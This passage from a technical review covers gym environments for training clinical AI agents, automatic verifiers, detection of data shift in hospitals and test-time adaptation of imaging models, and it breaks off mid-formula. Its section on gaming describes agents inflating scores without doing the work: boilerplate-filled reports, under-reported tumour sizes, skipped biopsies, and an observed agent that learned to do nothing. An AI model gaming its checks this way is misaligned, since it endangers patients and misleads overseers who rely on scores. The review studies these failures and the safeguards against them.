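Some gyms give the agent a database and have it write code to answer questions about the records. The answers are easy to check against the data. *MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known gym of this kind, draws on 12 existing collections for its 72,413 tasks, such as querying intensive-care records or calculating a clinical risk score. The agent can request data, run code and read error messages for up to 15 turns.

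Xu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights in two stages. It first imitated 2,137 successful runs by a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, and then learned from pairs of correct and faulty code. Its average score rose from 16.9% to 59.9% on eight internal sets of tasks, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% on four external sets, which it had not trained on. A model twice as large gained 46 points on the internal sets and nothing on the external ones. At least one external set comes from MIMIC, a hospital database that also supplied some of the training tasks, so the improvement did not carry over even to different tasks on similar records.

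Other gyms simulate patients. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Tsinghua University, a simulated hospital. The program picks a disease, and a language model, guided by a medical encyclopedia, invents a patient with a matching age, history, symptoms and test reports. The doctor agent sees everything except the disease. It learns without any change to the model's weights, by storing the cases it treats successfully and the rules it draws from failures. After a failure, it compares its decisions with the correct ones, writes a rule and tries again, and it keeps the rule only if the second attempt succeeds.

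Accuracy rose sharply in the simulation, for example from 9% to 82% on rheumatic heart disease. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, the trained agent scored 92.2%, against 88.2% for the same underlying model alone. Li and colleagues treat MedQA as a real-world test, but answering exam questions is very different from treating patients. The agents also read medical textbooks, so practice may not explain the whole gain. The developers chose the hospital's departments by having GPT-4 sort MedQA's test questions, which tailored the hospital to the exam.

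*MedAgentSim* (Almansoori, Kumar and Cholakkal, 2025) makes information harder for the doctor agent to get. The doctor must question a patient agent, and a third agent gives test results only if the doctor asks for them. The doctor stores cases in memory much as in Agent Hospital. With the Llama 3.3 model, accuracy on 106 scenarios based on MedQA rose from 54.7% to 70.8%, but only 5.7 of those 16.1 percentage points came from adding the memory. The rest came from step-by-step reasoning, a vote among several doctor agents and the agent that supplies test results, none of which involves learning from experience.

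The most demanding simulated patients are in *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a training environment from Google. It has 57,000 generated scenarios in which patients may hide facts, resist advice or try to mislead the agent. One patient, Wendi, is 33 and has swollen lips. She says she takes "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if asked. The name matters because ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, can cause this swelling. Consultations can last up to 60 messages, and another model grades them on six aspects of care, with penalties for dangerous mistakes.

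After reinforcement learning, the agent's diagnostic accuracy with these difficult patients rose from 81% to 88%, and it missed 31% fewer warning signs of serious illness. Clinicians who compared the two versions without knowing which was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. Their preference is better evidence than an automatic score because the training did not optimize for those clinicians' approval.

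A third kind of gym copies the software that hospital staff use. The potassium task takes place in one of these. *MedUIGym* (2026) goes further and has the agent work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would, on 15,739 tasks in a simulated record system. Two models trained in it improved on average, including on tasks from outside sources. Tasks that combined reading a chart, choosing a treatment and documenting it remained difficult for the twelve models in the main evaluation.

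Zhu and colleagues describe a broader environment, Healthcare AI Gym, with ten clinical domains, over 3,600 tasks and 135 tools. *Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* reports that agents trained there with ordinary reinforcement learning gradually stopped working in steps, used their tools less and produced long monologues instead. The paper attributes this to a score that arrives only at the end and doesn't show which steps helped. The remedy is a "teacher", a slowly updated average of the agent's own recent versions, which has access to each case's outcome and guides the agent at every turn. With this method the agent beat the version without reinforcement learning by an average of 3.9 percentage points and had the best result on 10 of 18 benchmarks.

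The table includes one more simulated hospital, *OpenHospital* (2026), in which physician agents gather experience over 22 batches of patients.

| Gym | What changes in the agent | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentGym | Weights | Eight internal task sets | 16.9% | 59.9% |
| MedAgentGym | Weights | Four external task sets | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Agent Hospital | Memory | Simulated patients with rheumatic heart disease | 9% | 82% |
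| Agent Hospital | Memory | MedQA exam questions | 88.2% | 92.2% |
| MedAgentSim | Memory (gain from memory alone) | 106 scenarios based on MedQA | 59.4% | 65.1% |
| OpenHospital | Stored experience | Diagnosis of simulated patients | 48.1% | 57.3% |
| ResidencyRL | Weights | Diagnosis of difficult simulated patients | 81.0% | 88.0% |

In the two gyms with results on both familiar and unfamiliar material, agents improved far more on the familiar material. A hospital considering a gym-trained agent should therefore first ask how closely the test resembled the training.

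### Four kinds of verifier

A simulated clinic is only as useful for training as the scores it gives the agent. Zhu and colleagues sort the automatic checks available in medicine into four kinds by how soon they produce a result.

Checks of internal consistency take milliseconds and do not require a known correct answer. If a report gives a tumour's diameter, it should agree with the outline the agent drew on the scan, and the report's conclusion should follow from its findings. A program can also check the report against templates and guidelines as soon as it is written. For example, a prostate MRI report must have every field of the standard form filled in, and a follow-up interval must fall within the recommended range.

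Checking a decision against a later test takes days to months. Pathology may confirm or refute a suspected cancer, and surgeons may find that a tumour has spread further than the scan suggested. The slowest check is the patient's outcome, such as survival or readmission to hospital. It is the closest to the goal of medicine, but it is hard to interpret because patients sometimes recover despite a bad decision or die despite a good one.

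The quick checks are therefore less reliable, since a report can be consistent and complete but still wrong. Simulated clinics partly avoid this trade-off between speed and reliability because they already contain the answers. An invented patient has a known disease, and a stored record may include the pathology result. But a record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received. If the agent chooses a different treatment, the simulated clinic has to simulate the outcome.

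### How agents game their scores

An agent games a score when it raises the score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. Zhu and colleagues expect agents to do this with every verifier that a computer can run, and they give three examples. An agent could pass a completeness check by filling every field of a report with boilerplate. It could pass a check for consistent measurements by under-reporting lesion sizes, so that a growing tumour looks stable across scans. It could also pass a guideline check by always recommending the safest follow-up interval, however urgent the case.

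An agent could exploit the slower checks too. If it earns points when pathology confirms its suspicions, it could recommend biopsies only for the most obvious tumours, because a doubtful lesion that nobody biopsies never counts against it. If it loses points for readmissions, it could advise patients against returning to hospital. All these predictions come from reasoning about the scores, not from recorded incidents.

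Mantravadi and colleagues observed gaming in their first training runs, which used an earlier set of 600 tasks, MedAgentBench v2. Many of the patients needed no treatment, so an agent that did nothing passed 41.7% of the tasks. Within 200 training steps, their agent had learned to do nothing. It passed none of the tasks that required an order, though its overall score could still have made it look mediocre rather than useless.

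They fixed this by removing many of the tasks in which doing nothing was correct. An agent that does nothing passes only 8.9% of the remaining 508 tasks. They also found faults in the grading, which matter because an agent trained with a faulty grader learns to match its mistakes. One grader used the current date to decide whether a follow-up CT scan was due, so the correct answer to 4 of its 30 tasks had changed as time passed. Other graders rejected correct orders for breaking formatting rules that were not in the instructions.

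In a milder observed case, EvoClinician learned a rule against requesting examination findings "that are not recorded", treating a fact about its simulator as a fact about medicine.

### What combined scores and human audits can fix

Zhu and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of check, so that an agent that games one loses points on another. For instance, if an agent under-reports a tumour's size, comparing its figure with the surgeon's measurement would expose this. They also recommend that people regularly audit a sample of the highest-scoring runs.

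A combined score works only if its checks miss different errors. If the agent draws its tumour outlines too small and reports diameters to match, it passes both the consistency and template checks, and the only check that could catch the error comes months later. The weights also matter. In the potassium gym, an agent that doesn't look at the record of a patient who needs nothing still scores 0.80, since it gains 1.0 for the right result and loses 0.20 for not looking. If most patients need nothing, that may be enough for the agent to keep skipping records.

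Audits can catch problems the score's designers overlooked, but they easily miss rare ones. Suppose one high-scoring run in 200 contains a dangerous shortcut. An auditor who reads 100 runs at random has a 61% chance of seeing no shortcuts, and would have to read about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The auditor also has to recognise the problem, and a report that understates a tumour's size looks normal to anyone who doesn't measure the scan again.

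People are more useful when they review results on separate cases as well as individual runs. *Cura 1T* describes training a healthcare model in rounds, with people deciding whether to keep each one. One round raised the headline scores but lowered performance on a held-out subset of cases, and the developers discarded it.

### From simulation to real care

The survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) warns that success in simulated cases "does not establish clinical validity". Some evidence is encouraging, though. Liévin and colleagues found that their agent also improved on specialist cancer cases without training on any. They also point to AMIE, an earlier Google system that learned from simulated consultations. It has since shown promising clinical reasoning in a prospective study with real patients.

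That study shows that an agent can learn in simulation and go on to do useful work with patients, but not how much of the gain from a gym carries over to real patients. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the same agent before and after gym training, both in the gym and on real consultations or unprocessed records. Agent Hospital, MedAgentSim and ResidencyRL do not make this comparison. MedAgentSim comes closest, reporting that accuracy rose from 36.8% to 79.5% on 288 cases from real hospital records. However, GPT-4o had first sorted each record into what the patient would say and what the tests would show, so the agent never worked from an unprocessed record. The gain also reflects everything MedAgentSim adds to the plain model, of which memory is only one part.

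Simulated consultations can be much shorter than real ones. Liévin and colleagues cite an average of about 150 spoken turns in real visits, but their gym allows only 60 messages. *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (2024) acknowledges that its simulated patients sometimes fall short of the actors who play patients in medical schools. As evidence of realism, Almansoori and colleagues report a test in which two doctors each watched four clips and guessed whether a human had replaced one of the agents. The doctors were wrong in five of eight guesses, but eight guesses are too few to establish much.

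The agent can learn from an invented patient only what went into inventing it. Agent Hospital's encyclopedia links shingles to being over 50, so the language model might make a shingles patient 55. After treating such patients, the doctor agent stores a rule that people over 50 are more likely to have shingles. The rule is true, but the agent has partly just recovered information that was already in the encyclopedia. Since the test patients come from the same generator, they can't reveal where the encyclopedia is wrong or how a particular hospital's patients differ from its descriptions.

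*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) deliberately uses simple, fully predictable simulators rather than realistic ones. This lets researchers see exactly how training changes which information the agent requests, when it stops asking and what it does next.

The same control lets a designer train an agent for changes in the clinic before they happen. Li and colleagues can set the age, sex, country and disease of their patients, so they could train an agent on a winter with ten times the usual influenza. The mix of patients can greatly change how two models compare. In the repaired set of tasks from Mantravadi and colleagues, 91% of patients need an order, and GPT-5.5 scores 78.7% against 74.2% for GPT-4o. For the patients who need no order, GPT-5.5 is right 93.3% of the time and GPT-4o only 68.9%. If nine in ten patients needed no order, as could easily be true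 in a real clinic, the same success rates would give GPT-5.5 about 92% and GPT-4o about 69%. The figures for patients who need no order are rough because they rest on 45 tasks, but a hospital should still recalculate any gym score for its own mix of patients.

Designers can also simulate missing data, for example by deleting the potassium result from a third of the records and checking that the agent orders a new test instead of guessing. The gym in *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026), however, answers every accepted request, even if the patient's record lacks the item the agent asked for. The log records which item the agent received, so a person can trace the error afterwards, but an agent that trains there may not learn what to do when a result isn't available.

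Preparing agents for new scanners is harder because most simulated clinics use text. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), however, lets agents practise on medical images with analysis tools. A designer could imitate another scanner by adding its noise and blur to these images, if someone knows what that scanner's images look like.

The designers of a simulated clinic cannot include a change that nobody has thought of. Agent Hospital can produce patients with COVID-19 because its encyclopedia has an entry for the disease. If the developers had used the early 2019 edition, a doctor agent could have treated 50,000 patients with respiratory disease without seeing a case of COVID-19, and its test scores would have been just as good.

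## Detecting a harmful shift in patient data

The designers of AI already in use had not foreseen COVID-19 either. In early 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital was using a model that warned staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software. The hospital switched it off in April because it was raising false alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many more feverish patients now had a virus.

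Staff can easily notice a large number of false alerts but are much less likely to notice that a model has begun to miss patients. Until they do, a self-improving agent may be learning from the misleading cases. A hospital therefore needs a routine for finding such changes early.

### A monitoring routine

The hospital first chooses a reference period in which people checked the agent's accuracy and found it acceptable. The period should cover a full year if possible, because a reference taken only from winter makes every July look like a shift. It should also stay fixed, because if staff compare each month only with the month before, a figure that rises by one percentage point a month can rise by 12 points in a year without anyone noticing.

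Staff then compare new patients with the reference by tracking the agent's inputs (such as patients' ages, laboratory values, missing fields and scanner models), its outputs (such as the share of patients it flags) and its accuracy against confirmed diagnoses. Accuracy matters most but takes the longest to measure. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, recommends using inputs and outputs as stand-ins for accuracy until diagnoses are confirmed, and periodically retesting the model on data from new patients.

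Each figure should be broken down by site and patient group. If an agent's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% at a clinic that sees a tenth of a hospital group's patients with the disease, sensitivity across the group falls only to 86%, which could be mistaken for chance. One participant in the interview study *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* described a model that did very well on one group of patients and then failed on others.

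Breaking the data down into more groups also produces more false alarms. A test with the usual 5% threshold, run every day for a year, will raise about 18 alarms even if nothing changes. Run separately at seven hospitals, it will raise about 128. A 1% threshold cuts this to about four per hospital, but takes longer to detect a real change. A sensible compromise is to investigate when a statistical alarm goes off, and to stop the agent from learning if its confirmed accuracy falls by more than an amount set in advance.

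Staff should find the cause of the shift before anyone changes the agent. The simplest explanations, such as a new form, a different unit of measurement or a broken data feed, are worth checking first. Because the agent modifies itself, staff also have to rule out its own changes as the cause. Running a frozen copy from the reference period on the same new patients helps them do this. If both the agent and the frozen copy flag more patients than they used to, the cause lies in the patients or their data.

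### One test, step by step

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard one for a single number per patient, such as an agent's risk score. Let F(s) be the share of patients whose score is s or lower. The test calculates F for the reference patients and for the new ones, and finds the score at which the two differ most:

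D = largest value of |F_reference(s) − F_new(s)|

With n reference patients and m new ones, the test reports a shift at the 5% level if

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

Suppose the hospital has 2,000 reference patients and 500 new ones, so the limit is 0.068. In the reference period, 70% of patients scored 0.2 or lower, but only 60% of the new patients do. If that is the widest gap, D is 0.10 and the test reports a shift. With only 100 new patients, the limit would be 0.139 and the test would not report a shift for the same gap. With 20,000 patients in each group, the limit would be about 0.014, so the test could report a difference too small to matter. Because the result depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the change, a hospital should look at D, not just at whether the test reports a shift.

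An X-ray is hard to reduce to one number, so a neural network called an encoder first turns each image into a list of numbers. A test called maximum mean discrepancy then measures how much more alike the images are within each period than between the two periods. To check whether this gap could be due to chance, a computer pools all the images and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a gap as large as the real one, the test detects a shift.

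### Why a change in the inputs is a poor guide to harm

These tests detect differences, and many differences are harmless. If a hospital opens a women's clinic and the share of female patients rises from 50% to 80%, any good input test will raise an alarm. But if the agent is equally accurate for men and women, its overall accuracy will not change.

A small change in the data can do a lot of damage and still be hard to detect. Suppose an update to the record system stops sending the agent one of its 90 inputs, the patient's oxygen level, and the agent treats a missing value as normal. The other 89 inputs are unchanged, so a test that combines all 90 may barely register the difference. But if the agent relies heavily on oxygen level to recognise pneumonia, it will immediately start missing cases.

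The correct diagnosis can change even when the patient data do not, as when the threshold for hypertension drops from 140 to 130 mmHg. Suppose that 300 patients in 1,000 have readings of 140 or more and another 150 have readings in the 130s. If an agent keeps applying the old threshold perfectly, its sensitivity falls from 100% to 67%, because it now misses 150 of the 450 patients with hypertension. A test that uses only the agent's inputs and outputs cannot detect this, however many patients it includes. Somebody has to read the new guideline or compare the agent's answers with diagnoses made under the new definition.

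Input and output tests are still useful because they are quick and don't need confirmed diagnoses. An alarm is a reason to look for harm, but the lack of one is weak evidence of safety.

### Mistaking a new scanner for more disease

The remedy depends on the kind of shift. If a disease has become more common, a simple formula can adjust the agent's risk estimates without retraining. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, show the effect of applying this formula to the wrong kind of shift.

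They used a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays from a Spanish collection in which about 3% of the images show the disease. They checked its calibration, meaning whether the stated risks match reality. Of the patients given a 20% risk, for example, about 20% should have pneumonia. When they raised the share of pneumonia images to 20%, calibration got worse, and the formula corrected it. When they instead raised one scanner type's share of the images from 40% to 90%, calibration also got worse, but it was much worse with the formula than without it. The formula also failed when they made both changes together. The results appear only as graphs, so the size of these effects is hard to state.

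In a hypothetical example, a new scanner makes every image look slightly more like pneumonia. The higher scores raise the formula's estimate of prevalence from 3% to 20%, which multiplies each patient's estimated odds of disease by about eight. A patient whose stated risk was 10% now has a stated risk of 47%, though neither the patient nor the disease has changed. A self-improving agent could make the same mistake without the formula if it treated its recent scores as evidence that pneumonia had become common.

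Roschewitz and colleagues also propose a way to tell the two apart, which works as follows:

1. Compare the new images with the reference images, using both the model's outputs and the encoder's summaries.
2. If either differs, estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the reference images so that the disease is as common in them as the estimate suggests.
4. Compare the summaries again. If the difference has gone, the shift was in prevalence alone.
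5. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed. Compare the outputs again to see whether prevalence has changed too.

The method compares both outputs and images because each comparison detects shifts that the other misses. On mammograms from 250 examinations, a test of outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes, while tests based on trained encoders detected at least 80%. The output test detected changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients less than 5% of the time, which is about its false alarm rate. Tests on the images missed more than half of the changes in prevalence. With 1,000 cases, the combined test detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time.

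*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, a later conference version, reports that with 500 images the method correctly classified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of shifts in scanners or patients' sex, and 75% of shifts that combined sex and prevalence. These are good results for a method that needs no diagnoses for the new images. But a hospital that applied corrections automatically would still act on a wrong classification fairly often, and combined shifts are probably the most common kind in practice.

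The team created the shifts by resampling existing collections, so every test case was a kind of shift that the method can identify. Those kinds don't include a change in the definition of a disease. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new kind of patient, because both change the images. Staff need the equipment log and the admission records to tell them apart.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

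*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough trial of this kind of monitoring. It used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general internal medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. The model used 91 items, mainly laboratory tests, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative details, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks.

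They trained the model on records up to 2018 and simulated live use with records from 2019 and 2020, so its predictions did not affect any patient's treatment. To detect shifts, they applied the maximum mean discrepancy test to the model's outputs, so monitoring did not require knowing which patients had died. They chose this approach because it had performed best on artificial shifts.

The monitor found differences between younger and older patients, and between patients who came from nursing homes or acute care centres and those who didn't, but not between men and women. Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but moving models from community to academic hospitals caused a shift and lowered AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived,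 so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Intuition can be a poor guide to which changes in laboratory testing will cause harm. In 2015, two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a much more sensitive one. The monitor detected no shift, though an engineer would probably have worried about this change most. At another hospital, doctors only changed how many of two familiar tests they ordered, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). The monitor detected a shift in both cases, and the model's performance fell in several groups of patients. After the BNP change, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the D-dimer change, it fell by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases and 0.11 for those with tumours.

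The drops for particular groups are rough estimates. The margins of error come from training the model five times with different random starting points, so they don't reflect how few patients some groups had. The lack of an alarm for troponin also may not mean the data were stable, because a monitor that sees only outputs can miss a change in the inputs, as the work on mammograms showed.

Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 pandemic period with the years before. When they tested a moving 14-day window, they found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A hospital that reviewed its model only once a year might have missed it.

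Next, they used the monitor's alarms to trigger retraining, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time, used a 1% threshold and retrained on the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for outcomes that arrive late. Training for longer made the model forget what it had learned earlier and overfit to recent patients. Retraining on all the patients also worked better than retraining only on those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly, so agents that store only their successes may learn less well too.

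Subasri and colleagues' main result is that updating the model during the pandemic improved on keeping it locked, but they report the gain as "Delta AUROC [SD], 0.44 [0.02]", with no unit or explanation. A plain difference of 0.44 is barely possible, because even if the updated model had been perfect, the locked one would have scored 0.56, little better than guessing. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups they describe, and the other gains in the article, from training on several hospitals' data, are 0.04 or 0.05. The decimal point may be misplaced, since 0.044 would be an ordinary gain, but this is a guess. The article supports the claim that updating helped (p = 0.007), but 0.44 is not a reliable figure for the size of the improvement.

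Another reason for caution is that the team compared many settings for the updates, apparently on the same 18 months for which they report the result. A hospital starting today would have to choose its settings without seeing future data. Subasri and colleagues say that thresholds need tuning for each task and dataset, and that only prospective validation can confirm that such updating is reliable.

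### A language-model agent on new notes

The Toronto model was a conventional predictor with a fixed list of inputs. An agent built on a language model reads free text, where a shift can be as subtle as a change in the usual phrasing. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few measurements of such an agent on both stored and incoming records.

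The agent looks for harm caused by immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can turn the immune system against healthy organs. It reads a clinical note and checks for six conditions, including inflammation of the lungs, liver and heart muscle. For each one, it determines whether the patient has the condition now or had it before, how severe it is, whether the clinician attributes it to the drug, and how certain the clinician is. The agent assesses detection and severity three times, and another model settles disagreements. It doesn't learn from its cases, so any change in its performance comes from changes in the notes.

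On 263 stored notes, the agent detected current conditions with an F1 of 0.92. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and a perfect score is 1. From May to July 2025, the agent ran silently on 884 new notes, judging them in near-real time without influencing care. Compared with human labels for the same notes, its F1 was 0.72 for current conditions and 0.79 for past ones.

The 0.92 score covers detection alone, while the later scores combine detection with judgements about the drug's role and the clinician's certainty, so they aren't directly comparable. But when those judgements were scored separately, F1 for the drug's role fell from at least 0.92 on the stored notes to 0.77 on the new ones, and F1 for certainty fell from at least 0.93 to 0.80. Performance probably did decline, though the exact size of the drop is unclear.

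Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop in F1 to changes in how clinicians document their work and in the mix of cases. The new notes were written years after many of the old ones, used different templates and described a wider range of illness. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. A fall in prevalence would also lower F1, because it lowers positive predictive value. For an agent with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, F1 is 0.91 if 40% of notes describe a condition, but only 0.77 if 10% do. A hospital that compares stored and new notes should therefore report sensitivity and specificity alongside F1.

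The decline was visible only because people had labelled all 884 notes. A warning sign that doesn't require labels might be more frequent disagreement among the agent's three attempts, which could mean the notes have become harder for it. Gallifant and colleagues did not test this method, which would miss any error that all three attempts share.

### How long a fall in sensitivity takes to show

Labels take time to accumulate. Suppose an agent that normally detects 90% of patients with a disease suddenly detects only 80%. The hospital checks the agent's results in batches of 70 patients with confirmed disease and raises an alarm if the agent missed 12 or more.

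In a batch of 70 confirmed cases, an agent with 90% sensitivity misses seven patients on average, and the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. If sensitivity drops to 80%, the agent misses 14 on average, and the chance of an alarm is about 77%. So even with this many cases, the hospital fails to notice the drop nearly a quarter of the time and has to wait for another batch.

If the hospital sees 200 patients a week and 5% have the disease, it gets 10 cases a week and needs seven weeks to collect 70. If confirmation takes another three weeks, the alarm comes ten weeks after the fall. By then, the agent has missed about 20 of the 100 patients with the disease instead of the usual 10. The table shows the weeks needed to collect 70 cases in other settings, not counting the time for confirmation.

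| Prevalence | 50 patients a week | 200 patients a week | 1,000 patients a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 140 | 35 | 7 |
| 5% | 28 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 7 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Smaller declines take far longer to detect. Noticing a fall from 90% to 85% about as reliably takes around 250 cases, or 25 weeks at 10 a week. Breaking the results down into smaller groups also slows detection. If the 200 patients are spread evenly over five sites, each site needs 35 weeks to collect 70 cases, so a problem at one site could go unnoticed for most of a year.

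By comparison, a test on 500 images takes two and a half weeks at 200 patients a week and doesn't have to wait for pathology. This speed is the best argument for monitoring inputs and outputs, despite the faults of these methods. A small hospital can also pool its confirmed cases with those of other hospitals that use the same version of the agent, but pooling can hide a fault in one hospital's scanner.

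The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the hospital eventually learns about every patient the agent missed. If doctors order a biopsy only when the agent suspects cancer, the patients it misses are never counted, and measured sensitivity can stay near 100% while true sensitivity falls. To measure sensitivity properly, the hospital has to obtain an independent diagnosis for at least a random sample of the patients the agent cleared. At 5% prevalence and 80% sensitivity, only about one in 90 cleared patients has the disease, so the sample must be large.

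## Learning at test time without confirmed diagnoses

A hospital may need ten weeks to confirm enough diagnoses to notice that its agent has become less sensitive. In the meantime, a self-improving agent could try to adapt to its new patients using only their data and its own answers.

From cases without confirmed diagnoses, an agent can fairly safely learn how a new scanner's images look or how a laboratory lays out its reports, but not what a disease looks like, because the diagnoses it would learn from may be wrong. It can use a simple formula to adjust its risk estimates for a change in prevalence, but only if an outside source shows that prevalence is what changed.

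### Re-estimating image statistics

Many networks that read medical images contain batch-normalization layers. Each layer subtracts an average from an internal measurement of the image and divides the result by a standard deviation, so that later layers receive numbers in the expected range. The network stores the average and standard deviation during training.

Suppose the stored average is 100 and the standard deviation is 20. A patch of normal tissue that measures 110 comes out as 0.5. A new scanner adds 30 to every measurement, so the same patch now measures 140 and comes out as 2, which later layers may treat as abnormal. If the network recalculates the average from the new scanner's images, it gets 130, and the patch comes out as 0.5 again.

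Recalculating the averages works if they moved because of the equipment, but it can do harm if they moved because of the patients. Suppose tumour measures 140 and normal tissue 100. When one patch in ten is tumour, the average is 104 and tumour is 36 above it. If the next batch comes from a cancer clinic and eight patches in ten are tumour, the average is 132 and tumour is only 8 above it. Recalculating has removed most of that difference, so the new average should come from a large batch with the usual mix of patients.

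### Minimizing the model's uncertainty

*Tent* (2020) also adjusts some of the network's weights. For each batch of images, the network gives a probability for every possible answer, and Tent measures the uncertainty of those probabilities as their entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy for two possible answers is 1 bit when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, 0.47 bits when they are 90% and 10%, and 0.08 bits when they are 99% and 1%. Tent then changes the weights that scale and shift the normalized measurements to reduce average entropy, and moves on to the next batch. A predicted tumour probability of 60% will tend to move towards 100%, and one of 40% towards zero.

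That helps if the network's initial prediction is usually right. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) show what happens when it isn't. They trained a network on breast tissue images from one hospital and used Tent to adapt it to other hospitals, where about half of the images showed tumour.

| New hospital | Images with tumour | Tumour calls before Tent | Tumour calls after Tent |
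|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

At hospital 4, the network classified too many images as "normal", and Tent mostly corrected this. At hospital 5, the change in the images had already put more than half of the tumours on the "normal" side of the network's dividing line. Tent pulls similar images closer together and further from the line without moving the line itself, so the remaining tumours ended up on the "normal" side too.

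The average across all pairs of hospitals hides these failures. Tent raised the average balanced accuracy of one type of network from 87.4% to 87.9%, even though accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, for a substantial fraction of the pairs. The result at hospital 5 suggests that entropy can need to be held back to protect the main task, although *Tent* argues that it does not, unlike some other training goals that need no labels.

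As a remedy, Nielen and colleagues propose giving each predicted answer equal total influence on the update, however often the network predicts it. This raised average balanced accuracy to 96.5%, with no collapses on these slides. But the method suits data with about as many tumour images as normal ones. If a network flags 10 patients in 1,000, each flagged patient would count 99 times as much as each unflagged patient, so a few false alarms could have a large effect on the update.

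### How adaptation has done on medical images

*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 methods on seven types of image. The networks had to outline an organ or a lesion, and were scored by the Dice coefficient, which is 0 if the network's outline does not overlap the expert's and 1 if the two match exactly. By the scores in the paper's tables, 18 of the 20 methods beat the unadapted network on chest X-rays, 16 on photographs of the retina, 9 on images of skin lesions and only 6 on pathology slides. Tent raised the score on chest X-rays from 0.91 to 0.93 but lowered it on pathology slides from 0.80 to 0.79.

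Yu and colleagues write that all four families of methods beat the unadapted network on average, but their figures show that three of the four did worse than it on pathology slides.

The method with the best Dice score on six of the seven image types changes the images rather than the network. It replaces a new image's broad variations in brightness with ones typical of the training images, and largely preserves edges and fine texture. On pathology slides, it raised the score from 0.80 to 0.87. This is some evidence that differences in appearance are the safest to adapt to without labels.

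*MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adapts an existing imaging model to a new hospital. A language model plans the experiments, and fixed rules determine whether an adapted version may replace the original. The paper compares the agent with simpler methods on ten such adaptations, which included prostate, heart, brain and retinal images. SAR and EATA are later versions of Tent that skip images they classify as unreliable.

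| Method | Labelled images from the new site | Average Dice | Moves made worse, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 0.483 | – |
| Re-estimated image statistics | 0 | 0.439 | 6 |
| Tent | 0 | 0.457 | 6 |
| SAR | 0 | 0.278 | 7 |
| EATA | 0 | 0.277 | 7 |
| MedAdaptAgent | 0 | 0.502 | 0 |
| MedAdaptAgent | 1 | 0.516 | 1 |
| MedAdaptAgent | 20 | 0.774 | 0 |

On one set of retinal images, SAR and EATA lowered the score from 0.74 to zero. On another set, the original model scored zero and none of the four standard methods improved it, presumably because they refine a model's existing answers and this model had no good ones. With 20 labelled images, the agent reached 0.66.

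Without labels, a hospital can't identify good adaptations by choosing the most confident version of the model. When Gu and colleagues tried this, they replaced nine of the ten original models, and five of the replacements performed worse. Their agent did better by accepting a change only when several signals agreed, including the model's confidence and a language model's visual comparison of the outlines. It accepted only two changes, and both were improvements.

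Labels helped mainly because the agent could train on them. The average was 0.774 when it did, but 0.527 when it could use the 20 labelled images only to choose among versions adapted without labels. The 0.774 is probably optimistic for new patients, because slices from one patient could appear in both the training and test images. Each experiment also ran only once. Still, outlining 20 images is perhaps an afternoon's work for a radiologist, and it helped far more than any of the methods without labels. *EviATTA* (2026) likewise argues for a small amount of expert guidance, on the grounds that a model's own confidence tends to be unreliable after a shift.

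### Correcting for a change in prevalence

At hospital 5, the network classified 15% of the images as tumour before Tent updated it. Without pathology results, staff could easily have concluded that the new hospital had fewer tumours. If that had been true, the right response would have been to leave the network unchanged and adjust its risk estimates.

The adjustment comes from Bayes' theorem. For a patient with a given set of findings:

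odds of disease = prevalence odds × (frequency of the findings in people with the disease ÷ their frequency in people without it)

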